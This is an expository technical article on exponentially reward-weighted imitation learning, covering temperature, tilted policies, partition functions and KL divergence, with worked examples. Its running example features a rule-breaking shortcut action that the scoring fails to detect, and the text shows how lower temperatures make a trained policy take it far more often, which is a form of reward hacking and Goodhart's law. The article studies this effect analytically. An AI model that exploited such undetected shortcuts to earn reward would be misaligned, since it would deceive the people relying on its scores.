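# Temperature and KL divergence in exponentially reward-weighted imitation

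## Imitating demonstrations that carry scores

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act by copying recorded examples of behaviour, called demonstrations. These may come from people driving cars or steering robot arms, or from an older computer program. Each demonstration often carries a score, called the reward, for how well it went. Exponentially reward-weighted imitation weights each demonstration in proportion to exp(reward/β), where β is a positive number called the temperature. At a very high temperature, all demonstrations count about equally and the learner behaves like the demonstrators. The best-scoring demonstrations far outweigh the others when the temperature is low, so the learner may spend most of its time doing things the demonstrators almost never did.

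### Policies and plain imitation

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, where a state is the situation the system is in. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each possible action a probability. Weighting the demonstrations changes these probabilities.

A small invented case is enough to follow most of the theory. There is one situation and there are four possible actions, which the demonstrators take with these probabilities:

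| Action | Probability among demonstrators | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 |

D is a shortcut that breaks the rules of the task, but the scoring does not detect this, so D earns the highest reward. The demonstrators' distribution over actions is the base policy, π0. Under π0, the reward has a mean of 0.72 and a variance of about 0.70.

Plain imitation, or behaviour cloning, turns copying into a prediction problem: given the state, predict what the demonstrator did. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) writes the objective in its usual form, as maximising the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each recorded action. Statisticians know this as maximum likelihood. Take 100 demonstrations in exactly the proportions of the table. The learner then looks for the four probabilities,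 summing to one, that maximise

50 log p(A) + 30 log p(B) + 19 log p(C) + 1 log p(D).

With natural logarithms, a policy that gives each action a probability of 0.25 scores −1.39 per demonstration. A policy that always does A scores minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to fifty of the recorded actions. The best possible score is about −1.07, which the learner reaches by matching the recorded frequencies of 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01. So plain imitation reproduces the base policy, including its 1% rate of cheating. *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) criticizes plain imitation for copying good and bad actions alike.

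### Putting the scores to use

Ignoring the scores is reasonable when all the demonstrators were good at the task, but it wastes information when the demonstrations vary in quality. Two other approaches are widely used.

One approach is to discard low-scoring demonstrations and imitate the rest. In the simple version that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the learner ranks whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) by their return, the total discounted reward, and keeps the top k per cent. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) describes imitation of curated or filtered data as the predominant way of fine-tuning large language models on examples. *CUA-Master* (2026), a recent case, trains agents to operate a computer and uses only trajectories that passed verification in the imitation stage.

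Filtering is already a form of optimisation. Qin and Springenberg show that, where rewards are sparse, imitating the filtered data maximises a lower bound on the objective of reinforcement learning, which trains a system directly to collect reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion more simply, by observing that dropping the failures amounts to weighting every trajectory by its reward, with a weight of zero for those whose reward is not positive. Its examples include STaR and ReST, two methods that train language models on their own better answers.

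The other option is to keep every demonstration but give some more weight. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) calls this a common strategy for imperfect demonstrations and notes that weights can apply to single state-action pairs, segments or whole trajectories. In robotics, *SARM* (2025) replaces the equal weights of behaviour cloning with weights based on how much progress a reward model predicts for each stretch of a demonstration, in tasks such as folding a T-shirt. *TOPReward* (2026) fine-tuned the same starting policy with and without reward-based weights, using 50 demonstrations, some of them noisy or poor, for each of six real-world tasks. There were only ten trials per task, but the weighted version completed more of the subtasks on all six.

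The exponential is one of several possible weights. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, set out the basic form, which is weighted maximum likelihood. They multiply the log probability of each recorded action by exp(return/β), then maximise as before. The exact solution is the tilted policy, πβ, which is the base policy multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

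In the four-action case, each A demonstration has a reward of 0, so its weight is exp(0) = 1 at any temperature. With β = 4, the single D demonstration has a weight of 2.7, which is small compared with the fifty As' combined weight of 50. With β = 1, its weight is 55, more than all the As together. With β = 0.5, its weight is 2,981, more than twice the combined weight of the other ninety-nine demonstrations. The data and the training procedure are the same in all three cases, and a developer could truthfully describe each as imitation.

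### KL divergence, nats and bits

To compare such cases one needs a number for how far the new policy has moved from the old. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(new || base) = Σ new(a) × log( new(a) / base(a) ),

where the sum runs over the actions a. The fraction inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the action is under the new policy than under the base policy. The divergence is the average of its logarithm, taken over the actions that the new policy chooses. When there are many states, one computes this for each state and averages.

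Suppose the base policy turns left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the new policy turns right with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 1.8 for right and 0.2 for left, and the natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.588 and −1.609. The KL divergence from the base policy is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms, so the same divergence is about 0.53 bits. A policy that always turned right would have a divergence of exactly one bit, or about 0.69 nats.

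The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It adds across independent decisions, so ten such left-or-right choices come to 3.7 nats. It becomes infinite if the new policy takes an action that the base policy never takes. Exact reward weighting cannot cause that, since there would be no demonstration of the action to weight.

Swapping the order of the two policies changes the KL divergence, from 0.37 to 0.51 nats in the left-or-right example. Plain imitation, as Wang and colleagues write it, minimises KL(demonstrators || learner), which is equivalent to maximising likelihood. KL(learner || demonstrators) measures how far reward has pulled the learner away from the demonstrators.

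### Divergence from the base policy as a measure of selection

Selection makes some behaviors more common than they would otherwise be, so measuring it requires a baseline. In reward-weighted imitation, the baseline is the base policy, which the learner would have copied without the scores. The KL divergence of a reward-selected policy from its base policy can then measure the amount of selection in nats.

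*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) uses the same construction in biology. It measures the KL divergence, in bits, between the distribution of genotypes under natural selection and the distribution that mutation and chance would produce without it. If selection fixes the nucleotide at n sites, and each site could have held any of four, the result is 2n bits. The definition also covers selection that only slightly changes the probabilities at many sites, which is very similar to what a mild temperature does to a policy.

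*Measuring Optimization Power*, an older essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests measuring an optimiser by how small a target it hits within the space of possible outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* restates this as the negative logarithm of the probability of doing at least as well under a default distribution. In the four-action case, reaching D has a default probability of 0.01, which gives 4.6 nats. A policy that always does D also has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base policy, so the two measures agree here.

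Reward-weighted imitation uses its demonstrations for importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting about exp(KL) samples are both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. For the policy that always does D, the KL is 4.6 nats and exp(4.6) is about 100, which is how many demonstrations it takes on average to see D once. A KL of ten nats would require about 22,000. These numbers are only orders of magnitude. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the original theorem leaves a range on either side of the threshold undecided, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition that settles it.

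People who train language models against a learned reward already monitor the KL divergence from the starting model during training, partly because a very large value can be the sign of a bug (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this divergence to measure how strongly a model had been optimised against its reward. They found clean trends within each method, but reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, in which a model drafts n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They advise against using KL to compare different optimisation methods.

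Part of their reason is that a policy can change without earning more reward. A policy that always does A is 0.69 nats from the base policy, but its mean reward has dropped from 0.72 to zero. KL divergence measures how much the policy changed, and we can attribute that change to reward only if we know what caused it. Under exact exponential weighting we do know, because only reward alters the relative odds of actions. Actual training runs can also drift for other reasons.

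### What β leaves open

Imitation can thus range from faithful copying to hard selection for reward, depending on the temperature β, the scale of the rewards and the spread of the demonstrators' behaviour. The scale matters because β is in the same units as the reward. Rescoring the four actions as 0, 10, 20 and 40 while leaving β at 1 would raise the weight of the lone D demonstration from 55 to about 2 × 10^17. Setting β to 10 would restore the original weights exactly. If all the demonstrators had done A every time, no temperature would have changed the result.

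The KL divergence does not have this defect, because it depends only on the two policies and not on the units of reward. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats it as a basic requirement that a measure stay the same when all utilities are multiplied by a constant. We would therefore like to know how many nats of selection a training run's temperature applied to its particular data.

This setting made a large difference in an experiment by Wang and colleagues in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Plain imitation of their recorded data earned a total reward of 2,710 per episode, while exponential weighting earned 5,583 at the mildest setting they tried and 9,492 at the strongest. To deal with the problem of units, they divided the scores by a running estimate of their typical size, so that a given setting would have roughly the same effect in different environments.

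Papers use β in opposite ways, which makes results like these easy to misread. Peng and colleagues divide by β and call it a temperature, so a smaller β selects more strongly. Wang and colleagues multiply by β, as do Gammelli and colleagues in one of their worked examples, so β = 0 is plain imitation and a larger β selects more strongly. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), which is about choosing among a language model's answers, also uses a larger β for stronger selection. The mildest setting in the racing experiment was β = 0.25, but a reader who took β for a temperature would expect that setting to be the most aggressive.

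From here on, β means the temperature, which divides the reward. A lower β favors high-reward demonstrations more strongly, and the method approaches plain imitation as β goes to infinity. λ stands for 1/β where that makes the algebra shorter. The four weighted racing runs used values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in the original notation, which correspond to temperatures of 4, 2, 1.33 and 1.

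## The exponentially tilted policy

At temperature β, exact reward weighting turns the base policy π0 into the tilted policy

πβ(a) = π0(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(a) × exp(r(a)/β),

where r(a) is the reward for action a and the sum runs over all the actions. Z, the partition function, is the average of exp(r/β) under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

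In the four-action case with β = 1,

Z = 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 2.718 + 0.19 × 7.389 + 0.01 × 54.60 ≈ 3.265.

Dividing each of the four terms by Z gives probabilities of about 0.153 for A, 0.250 for B, 0.430 for C and 0.167 for D. The tilted policy therefore cheats about one time in six, compared with one time in a hundred for the demonstrators.

Weighted maximum likelihood gives the same numbers. A demonstration with a weight of 2.718 affects the objective exactly as 2.718 copies of it would. The hundred demonstrations therefore count as 50 As, 81.5 Bs, 140.4 Cs and 54.6 Ds, or 326.5 in all. Maximum likelihood matches frequencies, so the probability of A is 50/326.5, or 0.153.

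When there are many states, the formula applies to each state separately, and each has its own Z. An "action" can also be a whole trajectory, as in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026).

The formula is much older than its use in machine learning. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) traces the principle behind it to Gibbs's work on statistical physics, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) points to information theory papers from 1966 and 1975. Physicists call πβ a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. If the base policy is uniform, πβ is the softmax function common in neural networks. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) recounts how control theorists and language model researchers each rediscovered the formula.

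### Reward minus a charge for divergence

The tilted policy is also the answer to a question that involves no demonstrations or weights. Suppose a developer can choose any policy π, wants a high expected reward R(π), and pays a charge of β for every nat of divergence from the base policy. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = R(π) − β KL(π || π0).

A policy that takes an action the base policy never takes has infinite divergence, so it cannot win. For any other policy, writing both terms as averages under π gives

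J(π) = β Σ π(a) × log( π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) / π(a) ).

By the definition of the tilted policy, π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) equals Z × πβ(a). Substituting this and taking Z out of the logarithm leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || πβ).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, because KL(π || πβ) is at least zero, and it is zero only when π and πβ are the same policy. Both facts follow from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which holds for every positive x with equality only at x = 1, by setting x = πβ(a)/π(a) and averaging over π. So πβ is the unique maximiser, and the maximum is β log Z.

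The rewritten objective also gives the score of every other policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which proves the result for finite sets, notes that a policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from πβ. With β = 1 in the four-action case, the maximum is log 3.265, about 1.18. The base policy has no divergence penalty, so it scores its mean reward of 0.72, a shortfall of 0.46. Always doing D gives a reward of 4 but a penalty of 4.61, for a score of −0.61, which is worse than plain imitation.

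### Capping the divergence

A developer might prefer to set a budget: get as much reward as possible while staying within c nats of the base policy. If the tilted policy at some β has a divergence of exactly c, it solves this problem too. Any other policy π has a lower J, which means

R(π) − β KL(π || π0) < R(πβ) − βc.

If π also stays within the budget, its KL term is at most βc, so R(π) must be less than R(πβ). Therefore no policy with the same divergence as πβ gets more reward.

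β is the Lagrange multiplier of the cap, meaning the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the cap loosens. The tilted policy at β = 1 is about 0.595 nats from the base policy, so a cap of 0.595 nats and a penalty of 1 per nat select the same policy, and raising the cap by 0.01 nats would increase the reward by about 0.01. In this example, a cap above 4.61 nats has no effect, because always doing D already fits within it and no policy achieves a higher reward.

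*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fixes a divergence budget in nats and adjusts the weight on the divergence throughout training to stay within it. The budget applies to the whole random process that generates an action, whose divergence is an upper bound on that of the action itself. After training on recorded data for 50 benchmark tasks, the method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 46% for the strongest alternative tested.

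### Invariances, odds and repeated tilting

Adding a constant k to every reward leaves the tilted policy unchanged. It multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z by exp(k/β), and these factors cancel. The constant can differ from state to state, since each state has its own Z.

Multiplying all the rewards and β by the same positive number also changes nothing, because the formula contains them only as the ratio r/β.

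At every temperature, the tilted policy gives an action zero probability exactly when the base policy does, because exp(r/β) is always positive and finite. Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022) prove this for general spaces, including continuous ones, in *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization*. Exact weighting can therefore make cheating common, but it cannot introduce a way of cheating that no demonstrator would use, or eliminate one that some demonstrators would use.

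For any two actions a and b that the base policy takes, Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. Taking logarithms gives

log( πβ(a)/πβ(b) ) = log( π0(a)/π0(b) ) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

The log odds between two actions therefore shift by the difference in their rewards divided by β, whatever other actions are available. Under the base policy, A is fifty times as likely as D. D's reward is higher by 4, so at β = 1 tilting multiplies its odds against A by exp(4), about 54.6, and D becomes slightly more likely than A. Two actions with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio at every temperature.

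By the same formula, if each reward may be wrong by up to ε, the log odds between two actions may be wrong by up to 2ε/β. Dong and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the policies tilted by the true and mistaken rewards is also at most 2ε/β, so halving the temperature β doubles this bound.

The probability of a single action can rise and then fall as the temperature drops, as C's does here:

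| Temperature β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (base policy) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.256 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.430 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.242 | 0.695 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An action gains probability only while its reward exceeds the current policy's average reward. C, with a reward of 2, gains probability until D raises that average above 2.

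Tilting twice adds the inverse temperatures. Tilting the base policy at β1 and then tilting the result at β2 multiplies π0(a) by exp(r(a)/β1) × exp(r(a)/β2), which is exp(r(a) × (1/β1 + 1/β2)). Two tilts at β = 1 give the same policy as a single tilt at β = 0.5, with a probability of about 0.695 for D. Perlaza and colleagues conclude that tilting in stages has no advantage over a single tilt. They also show that capping the divergence from an already tilted policy leads to another tilt of the original base. When a developer repeatedly trains on demonstrations from the latest policy, mild tilts in each round can therefore add up to a severe one.

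*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats π0 as a prior over actions, exp(r/β) as the likelihood of the evidence that the reward provides, and πβ as the posterior. This likelihood must be at most one, so the derivation assumes negative rewards. If the rewards have an upper bound, subtracting a large enough constant makes them all negative.

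### Very high and very low temperatures

As β goes to infinity, r/β goes to zero for each action, every weight approaches one, and πβ approaches π0.

As the temperature β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the actions with the highest reward among those the base policy takes. Let M be that reward. Subtracting M from every reward leaves the policy unchanged. The best actions then have a weight of exp(0) = 1 at any temperature, while the weight of every other action goes to zero as β does.

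If several actions tie for the maximum reward, the low-temperature limit divides the probability among them in the same proportions as the demonstrators did. If B also had a reward of 4, for example, the limit would give B a probability of 0.30/0.31, or about 97%, and D about 3%. Maximising reward alone would not determine this split, since every mixture of B and D earns 4.

Ties are normal when the reward is pass or fail. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that in this case the tilted policy approaches the base policy conditioned on passing as the temperature goes to zero. A learner gets the same policy by discarding the failures and imitating the rest, so filtering is the zero-temperature limit of exponential weighting.

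All this assumes that the learner can represent the tilted policy exactly. If it cannot, imitation and penalised reward maximisation may produce different policies, because they minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. Weighted maximum likelihood minimises KL(πβ || π), which heavily penalises the learner for assigning too little probability to actions that πβ takes. Maximising J minimises KL(π || πβ), which penalises the learner for taking actions that πβ rarely takes.

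Dymetman gives a small example in which a three-symbol sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. The learner chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot check the match directly. About 35% of the base policy's sequences pass. The learner that best imitates the passing sequences passes only about 39% of the time. Maximising J at β = 0.1 raises the pass rate to nearly 100%, but the learner produces the same sequence 97% of the time.

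In continuous action spaces, there may be no best action with positive probability. In that case, as β falls, the policy concentrates more tightly near the top of the reward range and its divergence from the base policy grows without limit.

### When the policy exists

The formula defines a policy only if Z is finite. Z is always finite when there are finitely many actions. It is also finite when the rewards have an upper bound M, because Z is then at most exp(M/β). Very low rewards cannot make Z infinite, since their weights are close to zero. If Z is finite at one temperature, it is finite at every higher one.

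If rewards have no upper bound, Z is finite only when high rewards become rare quickly enough under the base policy. Normally distributed rewards with variance σ² meet this condition at every temperature, and the tilt raises their mean by σ²/β without changing their variance.

When rewards have an exponential tail, the tilted policy exists only above a certain temperature. Suppose the probability of a reward above x is exp(−x/τ), so that the mean reward is τ. The integral for Z converges only when β is greater than τ, and then Z = β/(β − τ). The tilted rewards are also exponentially distributed, with mean τβ/(β − τ). With τ = 1, that mean is 2 at β = 2 and 11 at β = 1.1.

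With heavier tails, no temperature makes Z finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), goes to infinity with x for every positive t. For any x, Z is at least exp(x/β) times the probability that the reward exceeds x. Setting t = 1/β in the definition shows that this lower bound goes to infinity with x, so Z is infinite at every β.

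The penalised objective then has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if rewards under the base policy have a heavy upper tail and a finite mean, some policy achieves any desired mean reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. Suppose the probability of a reward above x is 1/x² for x above 1, which gives a mean of 2. Rewards above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to one in ten thousand, and otherwise keeps the base policy's proportions, has a mean reward of about 200. Its divergence is less than 0.002 nats, because the likelihood ratio is large only for those rewards, which the policy still rarely reaches. Policies that favour rewards further out in the tail can have a higher mean with less divergence, so the objective is unbounded however large the penalty β per nat is.

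Any finite set of demonstrations has a highest reward, so in a real training run the sum of the weights is finite and training returns a policy without visibly failing in this way. But if the underlying rewards are heavy-tailed, a few top-scoring demonstrations can dominate the sum, and adding more data may change the policy sharply.

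## The identity linking divergence, expected reward and the partition function

If Z is finite and the tilted policy has a finite expected reward, two numbers determine how far that policy is from the base policy:

KL(πβ || π0) = R(πβ)/β − log Z,

where R(πβ) is the expected reward under the tilted policy. The proof takes two lines. Dividing the formula for πβ(a) by π0(a) and taking logarithms gives

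log( πβ(a)/π0(a) ) = r(a)/β − log Z.

Averaging the left side over actions drawn from πβ gives the divergence. On the right, r(a)/β averages to R(πβ)/β, and log Z stays unchanged because it is the same for every action.

A demonstration of action a has weight exp(r(a)/β), so R(πβ)/β is the average log weight of the actions the trained policy takes. Z is the average weight among the demonstrations. The trained policy takes an action more often than the demonstrators did exactly when the action's weight exceeds Z.

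In the four-action case at β = 1, log Z is 1.183:

| Action | Probability under πβ | r/β | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.153 | 0 | −1.183 |
| B | 0.250 | 1 | −0.183 |
| C | 0.430 | 2 | 0.817 |
| D | 0.167 | 4 | 2.817 |

The expected reward is 1.778, so the divergence is 1.778 − 1.183, or about 0.595 nats (0.86 bits). Averaging the last column gives the same answer. D contributes 0.47 nats of the total, although the policy takes it only one time in six.

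When there are many states, the identity holds separately in each.

### The mistake of dropping log Z

In the example, dividing the expected reward by β without subtracting log Z gives 1.778 nats, about three times the true divergence. The omission is tempting because expected reward is easy to log during training, while log Z requires an average of exponential weights over everything the base policy might do.

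The shortened formula's result also depends on where the reward's zero lies. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the policy unchanged but changes the result to 11.778 nats. Subtracting 4 instead gives −2.222 nats, but a divergence cannot be negative. In the full identity, adding a constant k to every reward raises both terms by k/β, so their difference stays at 0.595 nats.

If no reward is negative, log Z is at least zero, so the shortened formula is an upper bound on the divergence. Replacing the expected reward with the maximum reward M gives a cruder bound, M/β. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) show how loose the cruder bound can be in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*. They fixed a base policy over eight outcomes and tried four arrangements of rewards between 0 and 1, some favouring common outcomes and some favouring rare ones. The true divergence was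 much larger when the high rewards went to rare outcomes, but M/β was the same for all four arrangements. In the four-action case, M/β is 8 nats at β = 0.5, although no tilt of that case's base policy can have a divergence above 4.61 nats.

### Derivatives in the inverse temperature

The effect of changing the temperature is easiest to see in terms of λ = 1/β. Differentiating log Z with respect to λ brings down a factor of r(a) in each term of the sum:

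d(log Z)/dλ = Σ π0(a) r(a) exp(λ r(a)) / Z = R(πβ).

The first derivative of log Z is therefore the expected reward under the tilted policy. The second derivative is the average of r² minus the square of the average of r, which is Var(r), the variance of the reward under that policy.

Writing the identity as KL = λ R(πβ) − log Z and applying the product rule gives

d(KL)/dλ = R(πβ) + λ Var(r) − R(πβ) = λ Var(r).

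Neither λ nor a variance can be negative, so the divergence never decreases as β decreases, as Dong and colleagues also prove. It strictly increases unless every action that the base policy takes has the same reward. The variance can increase or decrease as β decreases. In the example, it is 0.70 under the base policy, 1.48 at β = 1, and 1.15 at β = 0.5, where D accounts for most of the actions.

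*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses the general rule that, as λ changes, the tilted average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. Suppose the scores for A, B and C are right, but the shortcut D has a true value of zero. The average true value then rises from 0.68 under the base policy to about 1.11 near β = 1, where its covariance with the reward reaches zero. From β = 1 to β = 0.5, the average true value falls to 0.54, while the expected reward rises from 1.78 to 3.31.

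### β as an exchange rate

As λ increases, expected reward rises at the rate Var(r) and the divergence rises at the rate λ Var(r). At temperature β = 1/λ, expected reward therefore rises at a rate of β per nat of added divergence, whatever the base policy and the rewards are.

Lowering β from 1 to 0.9 in the four-action case raises the expected reward from 1.778 to 1.948 and the divergence from 0.595 to 0.774 nats. The reward rises by about 0.95 units per nat, which is between the rates at the two temperatures, 0.9 and 1.

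*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) gives the same interpretation from a different starting point. It models a decision-maker who improves on prior choice probabilities by searching, and derives a measure of search effort that grows with the logarithm of the expected number of samples needed to reach a target. The inverse temperature then sets the conversion rate between information and utility. In the penalised objective, the tilted policy is the point where a small increase in divergence would raise expected reward just enough to offset the added penalty.

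The rate is marginal, and the average rate is higher. By β = 1, the example policy has gained 1.058 units of reward over the demonstrators at a divergence of 0.595 nats, or about 1.78 units per nat, because it gained more reward per nat at higher temperatures. Multiplying the total divergence by the final β would therefore underestimate the gain.

Using the same temperature β in every state also distributes divergence efficiently across states. If the state frequencies are fixed, a small increase in divergence raises expected reward by β per nat in every state, so moving a little divergence from one state to another cannot raise the average reward. The divergence may still differ greatly between states.

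### The reverse divergence

Averaging the log likelihood ratio over the demonstrators' actions instead, and reversing its sign, gives the divergence in the other direction:

KL(π0 || πβ) = log Z − R(π0)/β.

At β = 1 this is 1.183 − 0.72, or about 0.463 nats, which matches plain imitation's shortfall from the best penalised score.

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, avoids computing log Z by rearranging this formula so that β log Z equals the base policy's mean reward plus β times the reverse divergence. During training, the method replaces the unknown tilted policy in that divergence with the current learner. Zhang also identifies published methods that replace β log Z with a constant. SPPO, which trains a language model on how often each answer beats the current model's answers, sets it to one half in its practical loss. A model's average win rate against itself is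 one half, so this amounts to leaving out the reverse divergence. The omission does little harm when the tilt is mild and more when it is strong.

Adding the two divergences cancels log Z:

KL(πβ || π0) + KL(π0 || πβ) = ( R(πβ) − R(π0) ) / β.

The sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, called the Jeffreys divergence, is the gain in mean reward divided by the temperature. In the example, where the temperature is 1, the sum is 0.595 + 0.463 = 1.058, which equals the gain in mean reward from 0.72 to 1.778.

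Evolutionary biology has the same equation. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, shows that the change in mean log fitness under selection equals the Jeffreys divergence between the populations before and after selection. The two results coincide if a type's fitness is exp(r/β), because its log fitness is then r/β. Frank argues that biologists should treat information as the basic quantity and the variances in their classical equations as an algebraic equivalent.

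Since the reverse divergence is never negative, the sum gives an upper bound:

KL(πβ || π0) ≤ ( R(πβ) − R(π0) ) / β.

The bound depends only on two mean rewards and the temperature, and unlike M/β it does not change when a constant is added to the reward. It also holds for policies that differ from the exact tilt, provided their penalised score is at least the base policy's, because their gain in mean reward must then be at least as large as their divergence penalty.

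The bound's tightness depends on the temperature. At β = 4 the bound is 0.049 nats, about twice the true value of 0.025, because the two divergences are nearly equal for mild tilts. At β = 0.5 the bound is 5.19 nats and the true value is 2.87. As β goes to zero, the bound becomes useless in this example because it grows without limit while the divergence approaches 4.61 nats.

### Nats do not add across rounds of training

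The identity extends to two tilted policies from the same base. If Z1 and Z2 are the partition functions at temperatures β1 and β2, then

KL(πβ2 || πβ1) = (1/β2 − 1/β1) R(πβ2) − log Z2 + log Z1.

*TGRL* (2026) derives this formula for a language model's next-token probabilities at two sampling temperatures. Setting β1 to infinity gives back the original identity.

The formula matters when a developer trains in rounds. Two rounds at β = 1 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. The first round moves the policy 0.595 nats from the demonstrators, and the second moves it 0.739 nats from the result of the first. A developer who added these divergences would report 1.33 nats, but the final policy is 2.87 nats from the demonstrators.

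Dymetman proves a three-point identity that accounts for the difference. The missing amount is the second round's increase in expected reward divided by the first round's temperature, here (3.315 − 1.778)/1, or about 1.54 nats. It is positive whenever expected reward rises in the second round. A developer who wants to know how much selection a policy has undergone in total has to compare it with the original base policy.

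### The best reward for a given divergence

The previous section showed that no policy with the same divergence as πβ earns more reward. The identity also shows how much less a competitor earns. For any policy π with the same divergence from the base policy as πβ,

R(πβ) − R(π) = β KL(π || πβ).

This follows from writing each policy's penalised score as β log Z minus β times its divergence from πβ, then subtracting one score from the other. The shortfall is zero only for πβ.

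A policy that takes the shortcut D a quarter of the time and otherwise acts like the demonstrators has a divergence of about 0.60 nats, nearly the same as the tilted policy's at β = 1. Its mean reward is only 1.52, compared with 1.78 for the tilted policy. It takes D more often but gets less reward because it does not use the difference between A and C.

The converse also holds. Among all policies with a given mean reward, the tilted policy has the smallest divergence. Dymetman proves this with a version of Pythagoras's theorem: if π and πβ have the same mean reward, then

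KL(π || π0) = KL(π || πβ) + KL(πβ || π0).

To reach a mean reward of 1.778 by adding only the shortcut, a policy would have to take D about 33% of the time, which would give a KL divergence of 0.89 nats instead of 0.595.

### The reward–divergence curve

Plotting expected reward against divergence for every temperature gives a curve that marks the limit of what any policy can achieve. These are some of its points in the four-action case:

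| Temperature β | Expected reward | KL from base (nats) | Average gain per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.720 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 0.914 | 0.025 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 1.150 | 0.115 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.778 | 0.595 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.315 | 2.871 | 0.90 |
| Approaching 0 | 4.000 | 4.605 | 0.71 |

The slope of the curve at each point is β, so the curve starts vertical at the base policy, flattens as β falls, and is horizontal at the maximum reward. For small divergences, the gain grows roughly as the square root of the divergence, so quadrupling the divergence roughly doubles the gain. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* reports that earlier experiments found this square-root pattern both for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of n answers.

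When some actions attain the maximum reward, the curve ends at a finite divergence, which Dymetman gives as −log of the probability that the base policy takes one of those actions. Here that is 4.61 nats.

The divergence along this curve and log Z form a Legendre pair, which means that each can be reconstructed from the tangents of the other. As a function of λ, log Z starts at zero and curves upwards, and its slope at each point is the expected reward. At λ = 1 its value is 1.183 and its slope is 1.778, so the tangent there crosses the vertical axis at −0.595. The divergence is the depth of that crossing below zero, 0.595. As a function of expected reward, the divergence has slope λ, and its tangent at an expected reward of 1.778 crosses the vertical axis at −1.183, which is minus log Z.

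This relationship also gives a lower bound on the divergence of any policy, however it was trained. For every β, KL(π || π0) is at least R(π)/β − log Z, with equality only for the tilted policy. For a policy with a mean reward of 3, the lower bound on its divergence from the base policy is 1.82 nats at β = 1 and 2.24 nats at β = 0.5. The best β gives a bound of about 2.28 nats, which a tilted policy attains. The bound can be very loose for a policy far from the tilted one. For example, always doing A has a divergence of 0.69 nats, but the bound at β = 1 is −1.18.

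Sweeping the temperature traces out the whole optimal trade-off, as Wang and colleagues note in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. Researchers also sweep it with trained models, whose measured points can lie below the optimal curve because training is imperfect. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) plots reward against divergence for several methods over a range of β. Its own method, DAR, has the best measured trade-off on all three datasets. But DAR's plotted divergence blends divergence from the initial model with divergence from the current policy during training, so its points are not directly comparable with a curve based on divergence from the initial model alone.

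## How many nats a given temperature applies

The temperature alone does not determine how strongly a training run selects for reward. Dymetman gives an example in which the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a developer wants the tilted policy to pass 90% of the time. This takes a temperature of 0.23 if the base policy passes 10% of the time, 0.45 if it passes half the time, and an infinite temperature if it already passes 90% of the time. The KL divergences from the base policy in these three cases are 1.76, 0.37 and 0 nats, respectively.

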